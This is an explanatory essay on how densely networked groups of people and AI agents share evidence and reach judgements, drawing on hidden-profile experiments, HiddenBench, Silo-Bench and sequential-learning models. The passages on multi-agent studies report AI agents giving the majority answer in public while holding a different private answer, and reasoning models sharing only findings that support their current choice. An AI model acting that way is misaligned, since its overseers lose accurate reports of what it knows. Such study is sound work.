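# Do tightly networked groups of humans and AI systems pool knowledge and values well?

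## What a tightly networked human-AI group is, and what judging well would mean

A mixed group contains both people and AI systems that exchange messages or see one another's answers. It is tightly networked when most members can read most of the others' messages or answers. Researchers study such groups in medical diagnosis, forecasting and office work, borrowing from older research on committees, crowds and networks of software agents. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) describes the understanding of how such groups think together as still in its infancy.

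Suppose a school district plans to give its pupils a homework chatbot and convenes a panel to recommend how the chatbot should behave. Eight people sit on the panel: two parents, two teachers, a counsellor, a lawyer, an engineer and a seventeen-year-old pupil. The other four members are AI agents, which are AI systems that can look things up and post messages without a person prompting each step. All twelve write in one online channel and read everything posted there. The hardest question they face is whether the chatbot should alert a parent when a pupil's messages suggest serious distress.

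Part of that item is factual. It depends on how often the chatbot would raise an alarm about a pupil who is fine, how many pupils would stop confiding in it once they knew it could raise alarms, and whether some parents would react in ways that make things worse, and for which pupils. Nobody on the panel knows the answers, but a year of use would provide rough ones and show how close today's estimates were. The panel also has to decide how much a pupil's privacy counts against a parent's wish to know, and how many false alarms are acceptable to get one pupil help in time, which no amount of use would settle.

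In practice, the two kinds of question are hard to separate. When the lawyer writes that alerts are too risky, the other eleven members cannot tell from that sentence whether the lawyer expects many false alarms or thinks each one is very serious.

### The parts of the group

Network researchers call the members of a group nodes and the links between them edges. A link exists when one member can see what another writes. Links can have a direction, as Cui and Yasseri (2024) point out in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*. This matters if the agents read every post while half the people skip whatever the agents write.

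Density is the share of possible links that exist. The twelve members of the school panel can form 66 pairs, and all 66 are linked, so the density is 1 and the group is fully connected. If the district had arranged the same twelve in a ring, each exchanging messages with only two neighbours, 12 of the 66 links would exist and the density would be about 0.18. News would still reach everybody, but it might take six steps instead of one.

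Message content is whatever travels along a link. It can be a bare answer ("about 10 percent false alarms"), an answer with a degree of confidence, an argument, or the document behind the argument. A bare answer is quick to read, but it doesn't let the reader check whether two members agree only because they read the same article.

Once members have answered, the group needs an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns their answers into one group answer. It might be a vote, an average or a weighted formula, and the choice can change the outcome. Suppose five members put the false-alarm rate at 5, 8, 10, 12 and 65 percent. The average is 20 percent and the median, the middle answer, is 10 percent. If the district will accept alerts only when the rate is below 15 percent, it will accept them if the group uses the median and reject them if it uses the average.

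Of the panel's 66 links, 28 join two people, 32 join a person and an AI, and 6 join two AIs. Hemmatian and colleagues note that such links differ in how much they can carry, how fast they carry it, how much of the message survives, who can see it, and how far the two members trust each other. Links between AIs can be fast, high-capacity and nearly lossless. Human attention and the translation between ordinary language and the model's internal representations both limit links between a person and an AI. Links between people are slow and noisy, but they carry tone, history and trust. Density counts links but not how much passes through them, so it understates how closely the AI members are connected. The four agents could draft, criticise and settle a joint position while the counsellor is still reading one long post.

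Trust between people and AI systems may also be uneven. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, raise the possibility that people expect an artificial partner to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. A parent on the panel might use an agent's summary of the evidence but never answer its questions.

Whoever runs an AI member can duplicate it, reset it or change its instructions, which nobody can do to the counsellor. Spreading copies of a few near-identical agents across a network can collapse its diversity without anyone noticing, a hazard that Hemmatian and colleagues say has no analogue in human groups. If all four agents run on the same model under different names, the panel has closer to nine separate sources of judgement than twelve. An official who wanted a particular result could add ten more agents within hours.

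A diagram of who writes to whom can miss links. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted forecasting, describes a new form of social influence in which many people privately consult a single authoritative source. If five of the eight people ask the same commercial chatbot about false alarms the evening before the meeting, they arrive already connected, though none of them has written to another.

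### Two standards

For factual questions, the standard is accuracy, meaning how close the group's answer comes to the truth. Accuracy has to be judged against a benchmark, such as the group's average member (a low bar) or its best member (a high bar). Because a discussion takes much longer than a poll, it should at least produce a more accurate answer.

In *The Wisdom of Crowds*, the 2004 book that made the subject popular, the journalist James Surowiecki uses "cognition problems" to mean both questions with a definite answer and questions on which some answers are clearly better than others, such as where to build a public swimming pool. Even with the pool, the better answer can be unclear, because the best site for the largest number of residents may be a poor one for those without a car, and measurement can't settle whom the town should favour. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in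 *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, kept to factual questions for a related reason. Researchers can watch opinions on abortion or nuclear power converge, but they have no correct answer against which to check whether the convergence helped the group.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have true answers, and the school panel has to decide before that is settled. When a question may have no true answer, the standard is whether the group represents its members' views fairly. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives one account of what this requires. Voters decide for themselves how their preferences turn into numbers, and each person counts once. If an AI system instead infers from people's statements how much they care, it assigns the weights in a way that hardly anyone can interpret, so people cannot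 give informed consent to the result. The paper grants that majority voting also gives an imperfect picture of the collective will, one that varies with the procedure and is sometimes paradoxical.

A workable test for the school panel is whether members' views counted by a rule they understood beforehand, and whether the recommendation still includes the minority's position. Agreement alone proves little, because the pupil may drop an objection either because the counsellor answered it or because eleven others disagreed, and the final vote looks the same. The second case is conformity, which means adopting the majority's view because it is the majority's view.

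This standard is hard to apply to AI members because "one person, one vote" has no obvious extension to members that someone can copy. The most defensible reading is probably that the group should represent the people's views, while the agents supply arguments and evidence. But even without a vote, an agent can still influence how eight people vote.

A group can meet one standard and fail the other. The panel could estimate the false-alarm rate almost perfectly and then let the two loudest members decide what the rate implies. It could also represent everyone's wishes faithfully when all of those wishes are based on a very inaccurate estimate of the rate.

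### The hopeful claim

The best-developed case for linking people through AI comes from Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who founded the company Unanimous AI and has a commercial interest in the idea. In *Collective Superintelligence*, Rosenberg (2025) argues that four to seven people can hold a thoughtful discussion, but that at ten or twelve it turns into a series of monologues, and above fifteen or twenty it becomes a presentation. Large organisations therefore rely on polls, surveys and prediction markets, which Rosenberg thinks waste what people are good at. A poll collects preferences without the reasons behind them, and it favours the most popular answer even when that answer is wrong.

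Rosenberg bases his proposal for a better system on a school of fish. Each fish senses only the movements of its neighbours, but the neighbourhoods overlap, so a warning crosses the whole school in moments. People cannot do the same, because nobody can follow two conversations at once. Rosenberg therefore proposes splitting a large group into subgroups small enough for conversation and putting an AI "surrogate agent" in each. Each surrogate summarises its subgroup's discussion and passes the summary to surrogates in other subgroups, which share it there in ordinary conversation. Surrogates add no outside information, but in the mixed version a second kind of agent contributes facts and analysis.

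In Rosenberg's example, 100 people are split into 14 subgroups of seven or eight, so only about 6 percent of the possible person-to-person links exist. The human network is sparse, but the AI surrogates can connect every subgroup to every other at the same time, so an idea from one subgroup can reach all the rest within minutes.

Rosenberg hopes such a group could solve problems better than any of its members, human or AI, and calls this "collective superintelligence". In Big Think, Rosenberg says AI would make the solutions smarter and humans would make them wiser. In VentureBeat's *The promise of collective superintelligence* (2023), Rosenberg worried that developers who try to build human values into a separate AI can promise alignment but can't predict whether it will last. Rosenberg argued that connecting people would be safer because human values would be "inherent at every level".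 Rosenberg also expects managers to hand important decisions to AI systems once those systems seem cleverer than the staff, and wants an alternative ready.

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, expect that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents networked with people rather than as a single mind. The economist Glen Weyl argues in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) that digital systems become dangerous when their builders separate them from people, because the systems then lack the feedback that would keep them in balance.

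Rosenberg makes one claim about accuracy and another about values, and the second does not follow from the first. A group might well become more accurate through its surrogates, but people's participation ensures only that their values enter the conversation. Whether the outcome reflects those values in fair proportion depends on what the surrogates pass on and how the group reaches a decision. Rosenberg and colleagues have tested the conversational method mostly on tasks that can be scored for accuracy, such as estimation and sports forecasting.

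### The sceptical claim

The opposing argument begins with a contest at a livestock fair in 1906, where about 800 people paid sixpence each to guess the weight of an ox after it was slaughtered and dressed. The scientist Francis Galton collected the 787 legible tickets. In Surowiecki's retelling, the guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

The explanation is statistical and doesn't require anyone in the crowd to have special talent. Every guess is the true weight plus an error. One butcher guesses high because he usually handles a heavier breed, and a clerk guesses low because he has never seen an ox up close. Averaging the guesses also averages the errors. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, a 2019 paper, states that the errors cancel when the guesses are independent and fall evenly on either side of the truth. Guesses are independent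 when one person's error gives no clue to another's. Under these conditions, overshoots and undershoots offset each other even if individual errors are large, and they tend to do so more completely with more guessers.

Voting works similarly. Suppose three members each have a 70 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 78 percent of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two members are wrong. If two members copy the third, the figure falls to 70 percent. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine decisions, adds the requirement that members do better than chance. If three independent members are each right only 40 percent of the time, their majority is right about 35 percent of the time.

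Surowiecki argues that the more a group's members influence one another, and the more personal contact they have, the less likely the group is to decide wisely, because they come to believe the same things and make the same mistakes. Each member may learn something from the others even as the group's decisions get worse.

Suppose the chatbot would raise 60 false alarms per thousand pupils, and three panel members privately guess 40, 50 and 90. Their average is 60, the correct figure. If they talk and all move to the average, the group's answer stays at 60 and each member is better informed than before. If the first two instead defer to the third, who sounds sure, the group's answer becomes 90 and looks unanimous. The harm comes from giving one person's error three times its former weight, not from convergence itself. Deferring to one member helps when that member knows the most, but tight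 links make it easy to defer to whoever spoke first.

Biased people who stay independent do a group no harm only if their biases point in different directions, so Surowiecki goes too far when he writes that independence is enough. Four copies of one model that exchange nothing may still make the same mistake, so cutting links does not guarantee independent errors.

Contact between members does not always ruin a group's judgment, either. *The functional aspects of selective exposure for collective decision-making under social influence*, a 2024 paper, cites crowds that chose product designs and predicted share prices well while their members were heavily influencing one another. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Petter Holme (2026) suspects that groups have mechanisms of collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence,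 and that nobody yet knows how the two balance among AI agents. Holme would like people to stop arguing about such agents by analogy with human society, and analogies with fish schools call for at least as much caution.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Rosenberg accepts that early votes in online forums set off herding and that loud or senior people distort meetings, but argues that fourteen parallel conversations produce fourteen different first ideas and that a domineering member can affect only one room. The camps still dispute whether that separation survives once surrogates start carrying ideas between the rooms.

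Sceptics also have to consider that isolated members can't share what they know. Suppose the counsellor is the only member who has read the results of a small trial in a neighbouring district. A poll of twelve isolated members gives the counsellor's estimate the same weight as each of the other eleven guesses. The others can use the trial's results only if the counsellor tells them about it.

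## Why groups fail to use what only one member knows

The counsellor could tell the other eleven members of the school panel about the neighbouring district's trial in a single post. But since the 1980s, psychologists have found that groups often decide without such information even when the person who has it is free to share it. They study this problem with a task called a hidden profile. The shared information, which all members have at the start, favours a wrong option. Members can identify the right option only by combining their private information, meaning facts that only one member has at the start.

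### The original experiment

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked university students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a profile of 16 items, such as positions on dormitory rules and course scheduling. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. Because the question had no objectively correct answer, "best" meant having the most qualities that other students had rated as desirable and important.

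The students read about the candidates alone and then met in groups of four. In 18 groups, every member read the full profiles, which listed eight good points and four bad ones for A, and four of each for B. In another 21, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of B's bad ones. Subtracting bad points from good, A scores 4 and B scores 0 on the full profiles, but A scores −2 and B scores 3 on the partial ones. Each member of a group read a different two of A's good points, so together they still had all eight.

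Candidate A won in 83 percent of the groups whose members had full profiles and in 24 percent of those whose members had partial ones. Among students with partial profiles, discussion raised the share who mistakenly preferred B from 61 percent to 75 percent. The students had a reason to ask each other for information, because the experimenters had told them that other members might know things they didn't.

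### Why shared facts crowd out private ones

Even when nobody hides anything, people in a discussion mention only some of what they know, so a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. This partly explains why groups fail to use what only one member knows. Suppose each member has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. In a group of four, a fact that one member knows has a 30 percent chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a 76 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁴). In a group of twelve, the chance rises to nearly 99 percent for a fact everyone knows but stays at 30 percent for a fact only one member knows. The 30 percent is invented, but the reasoning follows what Stasser and Titus call the biased sampling model.

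Early preferences add a second bias. Stasser and Titus argue that people more easily recall points in favour of the option they already like, and that others expect them to argue for it. If the counsellor leans towards alerts and the trial went badly, the trial may not come to mind. The students' memories fit this account. After discussion, those with partial profiles recalled more of the winner's good points than before, although most of them had already read those points. They did not reliably recall more of the winner's bad points, which other members could have told them.

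Once a shared fact comes up, members also tend to repeat it, which makes it seem more important. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, summarise a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod that covered 25 years of these experiments. Groups in which some facts were private discussed substantially more shared than private information, and they were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all knew every fact.

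In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes list information overload as another cause, since members may have too much to remember. They also point out that a group still gets the right answer if the unshared facts support the same choice as the facts everybody has. Experimenters build hidden profiles on purpose, so their results show what happens when a decision has this structure, but not how many real decisions have it.

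In their research review *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) distinguish discussing information from processing it, and argue that groups must do both intensively enough and without too much bias. A longer meeting may therefore do little good if members spend the extra time on the same one-sided set of facts.

People may search harder when they believe a question has a provably correct answer. Stasser and Stewart's *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992) tested this with a murder mystery, telling some groups that the evidence was enough to identify the culprit and others that it was not. Teams generally share more information when someone can demonstrate the answer. That may be a problem for the school panel. Nobody can demonstrate how much a pupil's privacy should count, so members might not mention facts that bear on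 the question.

### The same test with AI agents

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profile tasks for groups of AI agents. In one task, four community leaders have to evacuate a village to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by a driveway or walking trails. The leaders all know how to reach each place. They also all know that West City's hotels have supplies, East Town offers shelter and volunteers, the school on North Hill is usable but lacks privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Based on these seven shared facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice.

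Each leader also holds one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading to the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

No single fact rules out a destination. A high river alone doesn't flood the bridge, and a release of water may not matter if the river is low. A truck on its way to the tunnel sounds harmless, and the fire matters only to someone who knows where the truck is. Together, the first two facts mean that the bridge is about to flood, and the last two mean that the tunnel is blocked, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. The leaders have to share all four facts, because if the fourth leader never mentions the fire, the other three facts rule out the bridge and make East Town look like the obvious answer.

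Li and colleagues took five of the 65 tasks from earlier experiments on people, designed three themselves, and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write the other 57. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents, before any discussion, solved it at least 80 percent of the time when given all the facts and at most 20 percent of the time when given only their own share. During discussion the agents take turns writing one or two sentences. Unlike the students in 1985, they get no warning that other members may know different things.

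Li and colleagues tested 15 models from the 2025 generation of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. On average, 30.1 percent of agents chose the right option after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts chose it 80.7 percent of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best after discussion, at 67.1 percent, and GPT-5-Nano did no better than before it. Models that were larger or reasoned better alone were not reliably better at pooling facts. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to premature convergence, in which the group agrees before it has shared the available evidence. Typically one agent proposed East Town, another agreed, and the group never discussed the fire.

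For comparison, 24 groups of four people tried three of the tasks in a 15-minute online chat, with a small payment for choosing correctly. Before discussion 12.5 percent of them were right, and afterwards 38.5 percent were, compared with 60.4 percent with full information. GPT-4.1 agents on the same tasks went from 0.8 to 23.3 percent, compared with 73.3 percent with full information. Discussion closed a little over half of the gap between initial and full-information accuracy for people, and a little under a third of it for GPT-4.1. The comparison is too small to show that people pool facts better than AI agents in general, and none of the groups contained both.

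### What gets the facts out

On the three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10.8 percent after 5 rounds of discussion to 23.3 percent after 15, then fell to 13.3 percent after 20. Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the margins of error are wide enough that the fall could be due to chance. Prompts asking the agents to cooperate left accuracy between 20 and 24 percent. Telling the agents that their information differed raised it to 36.7 percent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7 percent.

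On 18 tasks, the researchers then required every agent to post all of its facts in its first message. In a separate condition, they added a "secretary" agent that summarised the discussion after each round. They also tried a short procedure that could be called exchange-then-decide. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts that matter for the decision and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Then each agent summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain, and votes.

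| Condition, 18 HiddenBench tasks | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Secretary summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange-then-decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent posts all its facts first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that these agents could work out the answer once they had the facts, so most of the failure must come from facts that nobody shared. The secretary could not fix that for GPT-4.1, since a summary contains only what somebody has already mentioned.

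Exchange-then-decide is the more useful result, because a real group can't always post everything it knows. It works without telling the agents that their facts differ. However, it combines an instruction to share facts with an instruction to doubt the leading option, and the experiment does not show which one made it work.

The starting figures, 3.7 and 17.3 percent, are also strangely low. GPT-4.1 scored 32.1 percent after ordinary discussion across all the four-agent tasks, and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0 percent across the whole benchmark. Chance alone does not easily explain the drops, because 15 of the 18 tasks were drawn at random. The accuracies reached with the procedure are safer to rely on than the size of the improvement.

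### Does dissent help?

Another remedy is to make sure that somebody disagrees. Stasser and Titus tried a mild form of this in other groups, where two members read profiles that favoured B and two read profiles that favoured C. They expected the conflict to make members look for more facts. Only 12 percent of these groups chose A, no better than the groups that leaned towards B from the start. Among all the groups with partial profiles, the only ones that chose A had at least two members who already preferred A when the discussion began. However, *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites later work, from 2006, in which dissent helped groups of people solve hidden profiles.

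With AI agents, the effect of assigned dissent depends heavily on the model. Li and colleagues told between one and four members of a four-agent group to take an adversarial stance. One such agent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3 to 49.2 percent, but with two it was only 34.2 percent. GPT-5-Mini rose from zero to 27.8 percent with one dissenter and to 36.1 percent with two or three. A single dissenter cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 88.9 to 30.6 percent. One likely reason is that an agent told to object will do so whether or not it has a fact to support the objection, so it can break up a correct agreement as easily as a hasty one.

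Sincere dissent may disappear before it does any good. Mansuri and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of how that happens, using three rates:

- *c* is how often an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- *a* is how often an agent that has done so also gives the majority's answer when asked privately.
- *γ* is how much more often agents who see dissent move to the right answer than to the wrong one, after allowing for how readily they reconsider at all.

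When nearly everyone starts out wrong, the few who are right win others over only if (1 − *c*)*γ* > *ca*, or equivalently *c* < *γ*/(*γ* + *a*), where *c* is how often dissenters give way. If *γ* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.6, dissenters must give way less than a quarter of the time. If *a* is 0.2, the limit rises to half.

To estimate these rates, Mansuri and colleagues ran groups of four or five agents on nine models and asked each agent for a public and a private answer. They do not assume that the private answer is what a model "really" believes. They told some groups that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement", and others that the team valued cohesion and discouraged contradicting colleagues. Agents gave in to the group more often when told that it valued cohesion, and groups gained less from discussion the further *c* rose above its limit.

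Getting agents to speak up was not enough, however. When the researchers forced agents on four models never to give way, only GPT-4o-mini, an older model, gained more from discussion. The other three already gave the same answer in public and in private, so they had no silent disagreement to reveal. The mathematical model also underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority. Groups recovered when private facts reached the discussion, and the equations leave those facts out because they track only answers. A dissenter who shares a fact, such as "the truck is in the tunnel", is probably much more useful than one who only says "I disagree".

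### Do larger groups do worse?

Li and colleagues report that these failures get worse as groups grow. With GPT-4.1, discussion improved accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three, 25.0 in groups of four, 6.4 in groups of five, 19.7 in groups of six and 0.6 in groups of seven. If this pattern held generally, it would count strongly against a twelve-member panel.

The evidence for it is weak. The decline is not steady, since groups of six did three times as well as groups of five. Each size also had its own tasks: 58 for groups of four, seven for groups of three and only five for each of the larger sizes. One or two unusually hard tasks could produce most of the pattern.

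The larger groups also had a harder task, apart from any effect of size on the conversation. The instructions for generating tasks give every member a private fact and require that the answer stay uncertain if any one of those facts is missing. Suppose each private fact has an 80 percent chance of coming up, independently of the rest and regardless of group size. A group of three would then bring up all its private facts 51 percent of the time (0.8³), and a group of seven would do so 21 percent of the time (0.8⁷). A cleaner test of group size would keep the evacuation task and its four private facts, and add members who know only the shared facts. The biased sampling model predicts that such groups would still do worse, because the extra members would create more chances to bring up what everyone knows.

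None of this work tests the effect of network density. In HiddenBench, every agent reads every message, so the failures occur in fully connected groups, but Li and colleagues did not compare these groups with sparser ones.

### Sharing facts and combining them

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 2 to 100 AI agents on 30 kinds of computing problem, such as finding the largest number in a list or sorting the list. The data was divided evenly among the agents, who could message one another, broadcast to everyone or use shared files. The average success rates for the three models, all from 2025, were 36.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9 percent for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2 percent for Qwen3-Next.

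Larger groups had more data to process, so Liu and colleagues also gave the whole input to a single agent. On the problems that need the most communication, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent succeeded 80 percent of the time with the amount of data meant for two agents, while two agents succeeded 41 percent of the time. With the amount meant for 50 agents, the single agent succeeded 26.7 percent of the time and the group of 50 never did.

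Liu and colleagues conclude that agents exchange information actively but can't combine it. One piece of evidence is that on the simplest problems DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.0 percent when near misses counted and 62.0 percent when they did not. But these scores don't show whether an agent's near miss came from adding up the data wrongly or from never receiving some of it.

In 37.2 percent of the runs the researchers classified from the logs, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others. In one group of 100, for example, an agent answered after contacting 28. In 29.9 percent of runs the agents ended with different answers, and in 28.6 percent an agent had all the data and still computed the wrong result. A run could fall into more than one category. Only the wrong computations clearly show a failure to combine facts. The most common failure, answering too early, resembles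 what happened in HiddenBench.

The remaining disagreement comes mostly from differences between the tasks. HiddenBench agents do not know that they hold different facts, but once they share them, they can find the answer in a few steps of elimination. Silo-Bench agents know that each of them has one slice of the data, so they have a clear reason to send it, but they then have to do exact calculations on as many as a hundred slices. A group can face both difficulties at once. If the school panel wanted to estimate false alarms from the records of 40 schools, somebody would first have to mention that the records existed, and the panel would then have to add them up correctly.

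### Results on newer models

Babu and colleagues repeated HiddenBench in August 2026 with models that included DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Groups of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents got 43.1 percent of the tasks right after ordinary discussion and 95.4 percent when they had all the facts and no discussion, so the gap remained with a newer model.

The researchers' own system, Consilience, adds a controller that manages the conversation without answering the question. Before each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The controller then has an agent challenge the leading option, asks the agent that differs most from the group to explain why, asks for a new fact, or calls on an agent that has said little. A version that follows fixed rules got every task right with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Across 12 models it averaged 83 percent, compared with 26 percent for ordinary discussion.

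The controller may not account for all of that. Consilience's prompts tell each agent which facts only it can see and encourage it to share evidence that matters, whereas the original HiddenBench agents had no such help. Babu and colleagues also removed the four moves one at a time. Removing calls on quiet agents lowered accuracy by an average of 4.6 points, removing requests for new facts by 3.8, and removing challenges by 1.2. Removing requests to explain a disagreement did not lower it. On 65 tasks, 4.6 points is only about three tasks, but the order suggests that asking for missing facts helps more than arguing about facts already shared. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) and *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tried AI systems in a similar role for groups of people.

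The experiments by Mansuri and colleagues, run in August and September 2026, included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Discussion brought large gains on HiddenBench. Here too the prompts had changed. Agents were told that each participant held a private piece of information, and in every round each agent was asked to reveal one such piece or decline. Neither this study nor Consilience covers the most capable models of late 2026, so we don't know how those models would do without such prompting.

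Agents volunteered less of what they knew in a second task, in which a five-member panel chooses between two job candidates by counting the findings in favour of each. Everyone reads a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. In the hardest version, each member also holds one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger. Each member therefore sees four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, although the panel as a whole has eight for the weaker and eleven for the stronger.

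On this task, models that reason at length before answering tended to share the findings that supported their current choice and leave out the rest, much as Stasser and Titus had proposed for people. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, made worse use of the evidence it saw, but it shared more of the decisive findings and gained more from discussion.

Mansuri and colleagues think the kind of fact matters. In HiddenBench, each private fact helps to eliminate an option, so its holder has an obvious reason to object, whereas a hiring finding only changes the count by one. The counsellor's small trial is probably more like a hiring finding and easy to leave out, because it would shift the panel's estimate a little without settling anything.

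## How dense networks make people count the same evidence twice

Suppose the counsellor does tell the school panel about the neighbouring district's trial, which went badly. The lawyer reads the post and writes that alerts would raise too many false alarms. A teacher reads both posts and agrees. When the engineer logs in, three members oppose alerts, but all three opinions rest on the same small trial. Treating them as three pieces of evidence would be double counting. Dense networks make this mistake easy, because members see both the original source and the people it has already influenced.

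### How the first signal comes to dominate

Economists study this with people who answer the same question one after another. Each person has some private information, called a private signal, and sees some of the earlier answers before giving their own.

Suppose the question is whether the chatbot's false-alarm rate would be below 15 percent, and each member states exactly how likely they think that is. If one clue doubles the odds and an independent clue triples them, together they multiply the odds by six. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so independent pieces of evidence can be added up, with positive numbers for evidence that the rate is below 15 percent and negative numbers for evidence that it is above.

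Dasaratha and He (2020), in *Network structure and naive sequential learning*, analyse people who wrongly assume that everyone they observe relied only on a private signal. They therefore add up the beliefs they see as if these were independent. Call the first three people's private signals *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃. The third person adds *s*₃ to the first person's belief, *s*₁, and the second person's, *s*₁ + *s*₂, and so counts *s*₁ twice.

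| Person | Belief if everyone sees all earlier beliefs | Belief if each sees only the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| First | *s*₁ | *s*₁ |
| Second | *s*₁ + *s*₂ | *s*₁ + *s*₂ |
| Third | 2*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ | *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ |
| Fourth | 4*s*₁ + 2*s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ | *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ |

In the fully connected group, *s*₁ reaches the fourth person by four routes: directly, through the second person, through the third, and through the second and then the third. The number of routes doubles with each new person. For the twelfth person, *s*₁ counts 1,024 times, which is half of the total weight, while their own signal counts once.

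Suppose the first person has one unit of evidence for a low rate and the next three have one unit each against it. The correct total is 1 − 3 = −2. In the fully connected group, the fourth person counts the first person's evidence four times and the second person's twice, gets 4 − 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, and is undecided. In the chain, the fourth person gets −2, because each person sees only the latest belief, which already includes all the earlier evidence. People in the fully connected group who understood this could do equally well by adding their own evidence to the latest belief and ignoring the older ones.

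Dasaratha and He also work out what happens in an endless line of such people. Everyone gives each earlier belief a weight *q* between 0 and 1, which stands in for density. Eventually they all agree and become certain, and the probability that they are certain of the wrong answer is

Φ(−(1/*σ*) × √((*q* + 2)/*q*)),

where *σ* measures how noisy the signals are and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the number in brackets into a probability. With *σ* = 2, a single signal points the right way 69 percent of the time. The group ends up wrong about 7 percent of the time if *q* is 0.25 and about 19 percent of the time if *q* is 1.

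The formula implies that the final verdict is only as reliable as (*q* + 2)/*q* independent signals combined correctly. For *q* = 1, that is three signals, no matter how many people have joined. Lowering *q* raises this number but makes early members learn more slowly, and if *q* is zero, members don't learn from each other at all.

### When people see only yes or no

The chain loses its advantage if people pass on only their answers, because others then can't tell a strong belief from a weak one. Even people who reason perfectly can then go wrong, through what economists since the early 1990s have called an information cascade.

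Suppose each private signal is right 70 percent of the time. The first two members of the panel both say yes. The third has a signal pointing to no, but two yeses outweigh one no, so the third also says yes. The fourth learns nothing from that answer, because the third would have said yes either way. The fourth therefore also follows the first two yeses, and so does everyone after. Both of the first two signals are wrong 9 percent of the time (0.3²), and all twelve members then agree on the wrong answer.

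Members could escape a cascade like this one by saying how sure they are and why. This would not prevent double counting, which happened in the earlier example even though everyone's belief was fully visible. To prevent that, members need to know which opinions share a source.

### An experiment on density

*An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2019, revised 2021) tested the prediction on 1,040 people recruited online. In groups of 40, participants took turns guessing whether a hidden state was "left" or "right", and earned 25 cents for each correct guess. Each person had a 25 percent chance of seeing any given earlier guess in the sparse networks and a 75 percent chance in the dense ones. Participants knew these percentages but not who had seen whose guesses. There were 130 groups of each kind.

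The researchers had decided in advance to look at the last eight people in each group. Anyone who used only their private signal would be right 69.2 percent of the time. Seeing other people's guesses raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points in the sparse networks and 4.1 in the dense ones. The last eight went against their own signals almost equally often in both kinds of network, but when they did, they were right 82 percent of the time in the sparse networks and 71 percent in the dense ones. The guesses they deferred to were a less reliable guide in the dense networks.

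Neither kind of group came close to using all its evidence. Dasaratha and He calculate that perfect reasoners in the dense network would be right at least 96.8 percent of the time by the 33rd position.

A second experiment, in 2020, removed the overlap. The first 32 people in each group saw nobody else's guess, and the people after them saw either about a quarter or about three quarters of those 32 independent guesses. This time density helped, with accuracy at 68.2 percent when people saw fewer guesses and 72.5 percent when they saw more. Both figures are low, probably because the first 32 faced an easier entry test and often misused their own signals. Still, the reversal is good evidence that hidden overlap, rather than too many opinions, caused the harm in the first experiment. The school panel could copy this design by having all twelve members write down an estimate before anyone reads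 the channel.

Averaged over all 40 members, accuracy did not differ significantly between sparse and dense networks, because density helped people who answered early and hurt those who answered late. Between the 10th and 20th positions, the dense groups were still slightly ahead, at 73.2 percent against 72.2. A twelve-member panel in which each member answered once would therefore finish before density did any harm. But panel members rarely answer only once, and after a few rounds of discussion they may have posted a hundred opinions, most of them reactions to earlier ones.

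### Averaging instead of adding

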